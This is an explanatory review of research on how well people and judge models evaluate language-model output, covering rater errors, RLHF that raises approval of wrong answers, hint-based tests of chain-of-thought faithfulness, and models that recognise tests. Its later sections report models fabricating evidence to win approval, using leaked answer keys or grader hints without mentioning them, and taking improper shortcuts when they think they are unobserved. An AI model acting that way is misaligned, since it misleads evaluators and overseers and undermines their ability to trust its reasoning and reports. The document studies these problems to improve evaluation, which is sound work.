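Before ChatGPT, researchers were already testing how well people judge machine writing. Their experiments are the strongest evidence against treating human judgement as the standard that automatic tests should match, although the best-known one has since turned out to have serious flaws.

### Guessing who wrote a text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether untrained readers could tell a model's writing from a person's. They collected stories, local news articles and recipes written by people, and generated the same kinds of text with two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3. Each of 780 crowd workers read five passages, some by people and some by one of the models, and rated how likely each was to be machine-written.

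Raters asked whether passages were written by a person or by GPT-2 answered correctly 57.9% of the time. Those judging GPT-3 were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The GPT-3 group was about as confident as the GPT-2 group and attributed about two-thirds of the passages to people, although each passage was equally likely to come from a person or the model.

The readers' explanations suggest why they did so badly. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only 25% concerned content. One reader of a GPT-3 story thought a machine would not understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

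Brief training helped only a little. Clark and colleagues tried three methods on another 1,170 people. The best one gave people three practice passages, with the correct answer and an explanation after each. It raised accuracy to only 55%, although the share of people's points that were about content, a more useful place to look, doubled to 50%.

The study shows that readers still relied on clumsy language to spot machine-written text after models had mostly stopped writing clumsily. Readers who fail to identify the author haven't necessarily believed anything false in the text, since a machine can also write a good recipe.

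### A benchmark that caught what raters missed

By 2023, developers were training small models on ChatGPT's answers as a cheap way to make them sound like large ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model gained from this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained several open models on conversations that people had shared online, then asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' replies to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. The workers, who did not know which model had written which reply, judged about 70% of the imitation model's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

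The researchers also ran automatic tests, including Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions scored by exact matching. The table shows the results for the largest model they trained, a version of Meta's LLaMA.

| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA before imitation | 20 |
| LLaMA trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
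| ChatGPT | 31 |

Broad imitation made the model slightly worse at answering factual questions while making it sound much more like ChatGPT. GPT-4 labelled 98% of its replies as authoritative in tone, up from 57% and the same share as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81% of the time, up from 13%. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

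In this case a simple benchmark revealed what people had missed. GPT-4, acting as a judge, missed it too, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Exact matching had an advantage because style doesn't affect its scores.

Gudibande and colleagues did not count the errors in the replies that raters preferred, so the study does not show how often raters approved a false answer. The 70% includes ties, and the raters' prompts differed from the benchmark's questions. The imitation model had become much better at following instructions, so it may really have been close to ChatGPT on many ordinary requests.

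### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured the missed errors more directly. One group of crowd workers checked replies for ten kinds of error, while another group gave the same replies an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the information in the user's request lowered it much less.

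In a second experiment, the three researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table shows the share of replies in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
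| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In replies written without instructions about tone, the crowd workers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They reported more than half as many as the researchers in cautious replies, but only about one-eleventh as many in assertive ones. The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive replies, even though those replies contained the most.

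The instructions affected length as well as tone. Cautious replies tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, so the crowd workers' figures would be hard to interpret without the researchers' own check. But the researchers knew what they expected to find, and they used small samples. They examined 300 replies for each kind of error, so if they divided these evenly among the five instructions, each percentage in the right-hand column is based on about 60 replies.

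Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes showed a reply that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to mark these replies as less factual, although a statement doesn't become false because it answers the wrong prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge each kind of error. A confident tone could create a favourable impression that influences those judgements too.

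Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score. Training a model to earn high scores may therefore make it more assertive without making it more accurate.

### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model better at getting wrong answers approved. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a second model, called the reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings.

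One task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators experienced in this kind of reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

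The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. Suppose a model gets 10 of 20 questions right, and an evaluator approves 9 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, for a false positive rate of 40%. After training, the model still gets 10 right and the evaluator still approves 9 of them, but now also approves 7 of the wrong answers, so the rate is 70%. Total approvals rise from 13 to 16, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the model had improved.

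Something similar happened in the study. Approval rose in every setting, while accuracy barely changed.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
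| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's abstract are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. After training, evaluators in the first row were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing.

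The trained model had become better at defending its mistakes. It contradicted itself less often and made up more convincing evidence. When asked about open-access journals, it invented economic statistics that led an evaluator to agree with its answer. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest test cases, because a pilot had shown that people tend to write only a few simple tests. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests.

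The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes in both cases, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

### Bugs in the training, and what remains

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the work, but noticed that their copy of the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

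They found two major problems in the reading task. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average length was about 5,000. They checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, which classified 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model also received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. Training was therefore more likely to make the model persuasive than correct.

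The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged the model's dense style, which evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. However, even with the shortened stories, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the new model or the reasoning step must explain some of the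 difference from the original.

They did not repeat the human evaluation. The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would approve those answers. They also did not rerun the programming experiment or the reading experiment behind the 24.1-point rise, though they expect the same faults to affect that reading experiment.

The original team told Chandna and colleagues that it had limited the information deliberately, because evaluators in real life can't check long texts either, and that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. The original team also argues that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid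 this. It still describes the deception as unintended, but accepts that what counts as unintended is open to debate.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' ratings. The flattering GPT-4o update is a likely example. But they doubt that the experiment shows how often or how strongly the incentive takes effect in normal training with paid annotators.

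The faults matter less when the question is whether people can spot a wrong answer. Experienced readers with the passage available still approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, regardless of how it became so persuasive. The study is good evidence that evaluators under time pressure can be poor judges, but weak evidence that ordinary training will produce a model that exploits them.

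### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Asking raters to explain their choices, as Clark and colleagues recommended, may not be enough if they often misjudge answers. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

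One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page then showed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

This is a small preprint by a single researcher, and the swaps were hard to detect because the page did not show the other reply. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. An unnoticed swap does not mean that the original choice was wrong. But people wrote justifications for replies they had not chosen that were as long as those for replies they had chosen, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a rater has checked the facts.

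Wu tried a similar trick on 15 judge models, calmly telling them they had preferred the other reply. Nine almost never accepted this, because their earlier answer was still in their context. But the models gave up their stated preference in a median of 91.4% of cases under explicit social pressure, so replacing human raters with judge models would introduce a different weakness.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer their answers in conversation. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human.

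Some of them would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the gap of about ten points is more informative than either figure alone. Claude was also slightly better at steering people toward correct answers (88.6% compared with 85.1%). The researchers' analysis of the conversations suggests that Claude expressed more conviction than the human partners, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive replies.

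People may even find a model's imitation more convincing than the real thing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators read programs containing mistakes, some written by students and some by a model imitating students. They judged 164 of the model's 196 programs to be human work. That figure covers only the model's programs, so it could reflect a tendency to call any program human. The plausibility ratings are more informative because they cover both kinds of program, and the model's mistakes averaged 4.27 while the students' averaged 3.78. The model's errors were tidy, textbook ones, and the students' were messier.

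Other raters may hardly read the text. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on judgements from crowd workers who had been screened and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, although the error in the check was deliberately easy to see. The language models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the task is partly subjective.

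These studies provide little evidence about the best models of 2026, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Wu's pairs of replies came from an older public dataset. Newer models generally make fewer factual mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for raters to find.

### Time, knowledge and wording

Raters can misjudge an answer because they have too little time, know too little about the subject, or are persuaded by the wording. Most of these experiments do not separate the three causes, so the evidence that raters fail is better than the evidence on how to help them.

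The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were clearly short of time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but they had only three minutes. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so people can evidently answer such questions given time to read. But those people did not have a model arguing for the wrong answer. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but we can't tell how much because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit.

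The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study may also have been rushing. They earned 60p for checking a pair of replies for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was just over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Longer tasks can overload raters. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed models' answers over several rounds reported an overwhelming mental load, as did the analysts who studied their work. The evaluators relied heavily on surface features such as an answer's length, formality and number of citations. Extra time is therefore more likely to help if each rater also has fewer answers to check.

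Expert raters can only partly make up for crowd workers' lack of knowledge. When the models had no instruction about tone, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in nearly five times as many replies as their crowd workers did. Knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers may also have taken more care. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians had the relevant knowledge but still missed most of the planted errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the researchers marked errors in summaries themselves because they considered the task too hard for crowd workers. The total still rose by 31% when they reviewed further errors suggested by a model.

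Access to sources is not enough if raters don't use them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the workers still missed most of the errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage, but the model sometimes quoted it selectively to support a wrong answer. The raters who checked AI search engines in 2023 had to judge each sentence against the cited pages, and they did much better at finding unsupported claims. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but sources seem to help most when raters have to record what the source says about each claim.

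The effect of wording is the hardest to remove. Only Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone. Their checks found the most errors in the assertive replies, so a confident tone does not seem to have stopped them from looking for errors. But their verdicts were the standard for the comparison, so the study can't reveal errors they missed. Paying people to be right was not enough to keep them from being misled in the quiz or in Wen and colleagues' study. The quiz also banned web searches, so it did not test whether looking up the answer would have protected people from a persuasive partner.

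Feedback may help raters. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, apparently because people learned that its advice was unreliable. Raters who never find out which of the answers they approved were wrong have no chance to learn this. Clark and colleagues' most successful training also gave people the correct answer after each practice passage, but it covered only three passages and improved their accuracy by about five percentage points.

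## Explanations that raise trust without showing how the answer was reached

Someone who can't judge an answer may ask for the reasons behind it. Language models readily give them, and many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. These explanations make an answer transparent only if the reasons they give are the ones that produced it. Whether a cited page supports the answer is a separate question.

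Suppose the man who lost his job tells the chatbot that a friend at the council thinks he can get the rent grant. The chatbot replies that he qualifies because he rents his home, has little in savings and has lived in the district for over a year. The man can't tell from this reply whether the model worked from those three facts or followed the friend's opinion and added suitable reasons. If it followed the friend's opinion, it might also say yes to someone with too much in savings.

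### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Researchers had often confused the two.

Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility from the text, because plausibility depends on their own reaction. To judge its faithfulness, they would have to know what happened inside the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should keep human judgements of an explanation's quality out of tests of its faithfulness. A benefits adviser could use professional knowledge to confirm that the three reasons are good grounds for awarding the grant, but not that the model used them.

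An explanation can even improve people's decisions without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that influenced a model, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the highlighting looks sensible only beside correct answers. These explanations would appear successful in a trial that measured only users' results.

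Faithfulness matters most when people act on the reasons themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation cites previous convictions but the prediction depended on the defendant's address, the judge has no reason to object.

### What people think a model knows

Explanations can also give people the wrong idea of how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers used the probability it gave to each letter from A to D. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true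 and recorded the probability of "true". Chatbots don't usually show users these probabilities.

The study had 301 participants in the United States. Each saw 40 questions paired with models' answers and, usually, explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2.

A person's estimates are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they rate as 80% likely to be right are right. Suppose someone rates 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 60%. If 36 of the first group (60%) and 20 of the second (50%) are right, the estimates are too high by 30 and 10 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 22 points, or a calibration error of 0.22.

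A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, 56 of the 100 answers are right, so a person who rated every answer "56%" would have a calibration error of zero. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

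| Measure | Source of the answers | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
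| | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities distinguished them much more accurately. People also trusted the answers too much. The difference in calibration error between people and the model, which the researchers call the calibration gap, was large for the two older models but small for GPT-4o mini.

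The choice of questions made trust look more misplaced than it would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly. On a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time, so a user who trusted it would have been wrong less often.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Length also helped replies win votes on Arena, though the longer replies there may have contained more useful content.

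People did pay attention to the stated certainty, which suggested that matching it to the model's real confidence might help. The researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. Both measures improved for all three models, as the last column of the table shows.

This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the improvement was smaller but still present, with a calibration error of 0.203 and discrimination of 0.649.

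Matched wording made participants' trust better calibrated, but in the multiple-choice experiments, where they also gave their own answers, it did not make those answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find the right answer after learning that the model's was doubtful. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Users who can look the answer up or ask an expert might benefit more.

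Matched wording did not make the explanations more faithful either. In every experiment, the model answered first and then explained its answer in response to a second prompt. In the later experiment, that prompt also specified how sure the model should sound. The man applying for the rent grant would know better how far to rely on such a reply, but he still would not know whether his friend's opinion had decided it.

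### The hint experiment

Reasoning models write a long text, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer. Because it comes first, it might faithfully describe how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test this by changing one thing in the prompt and seeing what happens.

Suppose a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and it answers B. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, because the rest of the prompt is the same. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. If the model still answers B, or changes to D, the researcher excludes the case. The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed to match the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it.

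A person who read only the second reply might notice that it doesn't mention the professor, but couldn't tell whether the professor had influenced the answer. Comparing the two replies would show that, and a program can compare them by matching letters.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes these explanations as rationalisations of answers that came from superficial cues.

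In 2025 Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that, unlike those above, had been trained specifically to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so here too, length was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

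Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. He asked them 498 questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the total. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

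| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

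Some of these changes may be coincidences, in which case the model had no influence to report. When Young gave no written hint and only moved the wrong answer to first place, 186 of 5,976 answers changed to it. Coincidences at that rate would make little difference to most rows of the table but could explain part of the low figure in the first row.

The higher rates in Young's study don't show that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young points out that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

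The judging method had a large effect on the results. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's other method accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and passed the remaining cases to three judge models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% from Sonnet. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 98.9% and 68.3%. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion, which may explain much of the difference. Young did not have people label a sample, so we can't tell which method is closer to careful human judgment.

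People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they might have replied briefly and left out the rest of their reasoning too.

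Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines it on standard tests with ordinary prompts. One warning sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different arguments each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the reverse is true. Reasoning models did better than others but were not completely faithful.

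No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can only measure faithfulness indirectly, using methods that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

### What people see in a model's reasoning

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a chain of thought matter. They took two models' reasoning on easy school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If that sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one.

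Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

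In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the model later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The earlier sentence that mattered to this statement was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the question.

The example also shows a limit of the test. Without that filler sentence, the model began a different next step but could still have reached the same total by a similar method, so participants may have understood the mathematics and misjudged only how the text would continue. They also did much better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%), so people's ability to follow a chain of thought may depend heavily on the model.

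### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Jacovi and Goldberg thought completely faithful explanations would probably never exist, because any explanation leaves something out. They proposed measuring how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of rejecting every method that sometimes fails. Someone who monitors a model for misconduct can use an incomplete explanation if it often reveals the misconduct. Young credits a similar argument to Baker and colleagues.

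Young's own results give this some support. Models most often acknowledged the hints that a monitor would most want to know about, which were the grader and the leaked answer key. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Suppose a model takes 100 answers from a leaked key and mentions the key in its reasoning for 79 of them. A monitor who reads the reasoning can investigate those 79 cases, which might all have looked normal from the answers alone. But the other 21 look like honest work, so reasoning that doesn't mention the key is weak evidence that the model solved a question itself. Models can also disclose such shortcuts far less often. Young reports that when reinforcement learning led models in Anthropic's study to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in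 their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A model's reasoning can also help explain why it failed a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November, that tested whether six models respected warnings. The models passed in 46.1% of attempts. They passed 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified in their reasoning what the test measured, but only 22.8% when they assumed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions. In the second case, a model may have mistaken a genuine warning for an attack and therefore ignored it. The pass rate alone would not have suggested this explanation, although the study does not prove that the mistaken assumption caused the failures.

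### Models that recognise a test

The same study found that the six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer, though the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

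If a model behaves differently when tested, both automatic and human evaluation are weakened, because both observe it only during the test. A clinician could grade every reply in a simulated crisis correctly, but the grades would be misleading if the model behaved differently with real patients. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures draw on the model's internal activity, so they can include cases where it never mentioned a test. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step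 Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that measured such a change in another Anthropic model by adding one line to a prompt. When the line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, at 53% and 57%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls the results very tentative.

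## Combining human and automatic grading

Judge models and people don't always fail on the same answers, so combining their grades can be more accurate than using either alone. Better grading can reveal more about the behaviour a test records, but it cannot stop a model from recognising the test and changing its behaviour.

### Correcting a judge with a sample of human verdicts

When a judge model reports a failure rate, the true rate may be higher or lower. People can estimate the difference by grading a random sample of answers that the judge grades too. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The calculation is simple:

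corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge marks 8% of 10,000 answers unsafe. People and the judge then both grade another 500 answers from the same source.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| People: safe | 5 | 440 | 445 |
| Total | 35 | 465 | 500 |

People marked 11% of the sample unsafe and the judge marked 7%, so the judge's rate was 4 points too low. Adding those 4 points to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

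Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Let n be the number of answers that only the judge graded, p the judge's rate on them, and m the size of the human sample. If the judge missed a share a of the sample and wrongly flagged a share b, then

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (a + b − (a − b)²)/m

Here the judge missed 25 of the 500 answers (5%) and wrongly flagged 5 (1%). The variance is 0.08 × 0.92/10,000 + (0.06 − 0.0016)/500, or about 0.000124. Its square root is 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points.

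| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 8% | 0.5 points |
| People alone, 500 answers | 11% | 2.7 points |
| Judge corrected by people | 12% | 2.2 points |

The judge's own figure has the narrowest margin of error, but that margin covers only the chance selection of test answers, not the judge's mistakes. The corrected figure is slightly more precise than one based on the human verdicts alone. Without the judge, people would need to grade about 790 answers to reach the same margin, so using it saves them grading about 290.

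The saving depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual answers. A judge that missed 8% of the sample and wrongly flagged 4% would also report a rate of 7%, but the margin would be about 3.1 points, wider than if the judge were ignored. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight. In the example, the better judge would get about three-quarters of full weight, with a margin of 2.1 points, and the worse one about a third, with a margin of 2.6 points.

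That protection is reliable only in large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels. The paper's software requires at least 15 human-labelled items before it reports statistics based on a judge.

An older method uses the judge's error rates instead. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge flagged 30 of the 55 unsafe answers and 5 of the 445 safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag 8% of answers if 12.9% were actually unsafe, but the margin of error on that estimate is more than 3 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is always less precise than prediction-powered inference.

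All of these calculations assume that the human labels are right and that the sample is drawn at random from the answers in question. If people miss one unsafe answer in five, a true rate of 15% will look like 12%, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more certain. In the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians missed a far larger share of the planted faults than one in five.

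The method also corrects only the overall rate, not individual verdicts. If 12% of the 10,000 answers are unsafe, about 1,200 are unsafe in total. The judge flagged 800 answers, of which about 690 are probably unsafe. The developer now knows that the judge missed roughly 500 unsafe answers, but not which ones.

### Experts write the criteria and a model applies them

Experts can also help before grading starts by telling the grader what to look for. OpenAI took this approach with HealthBench (2025), which tests how models respond to health questions. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion describes something a reply should or should not contain and carries positive or negative points. The grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

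For the rent grant, a benefits adviser might give 2 points for each of the first three conditions, 6 points for the 30-day deadline, and −6 for stating a wrong deadline. The chatbot's reply, which omits the deadline, would score 6 out of 12. A reply that gave the deadline as 90 days would score 0. Both replies had scored almost full marks for overlap with a reference answer.

Written criteria should also make omissions easier to find, because they give the judge a specific statement to look for. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact judge still missed most omissions, but the model had drawn up the list of facts itself.

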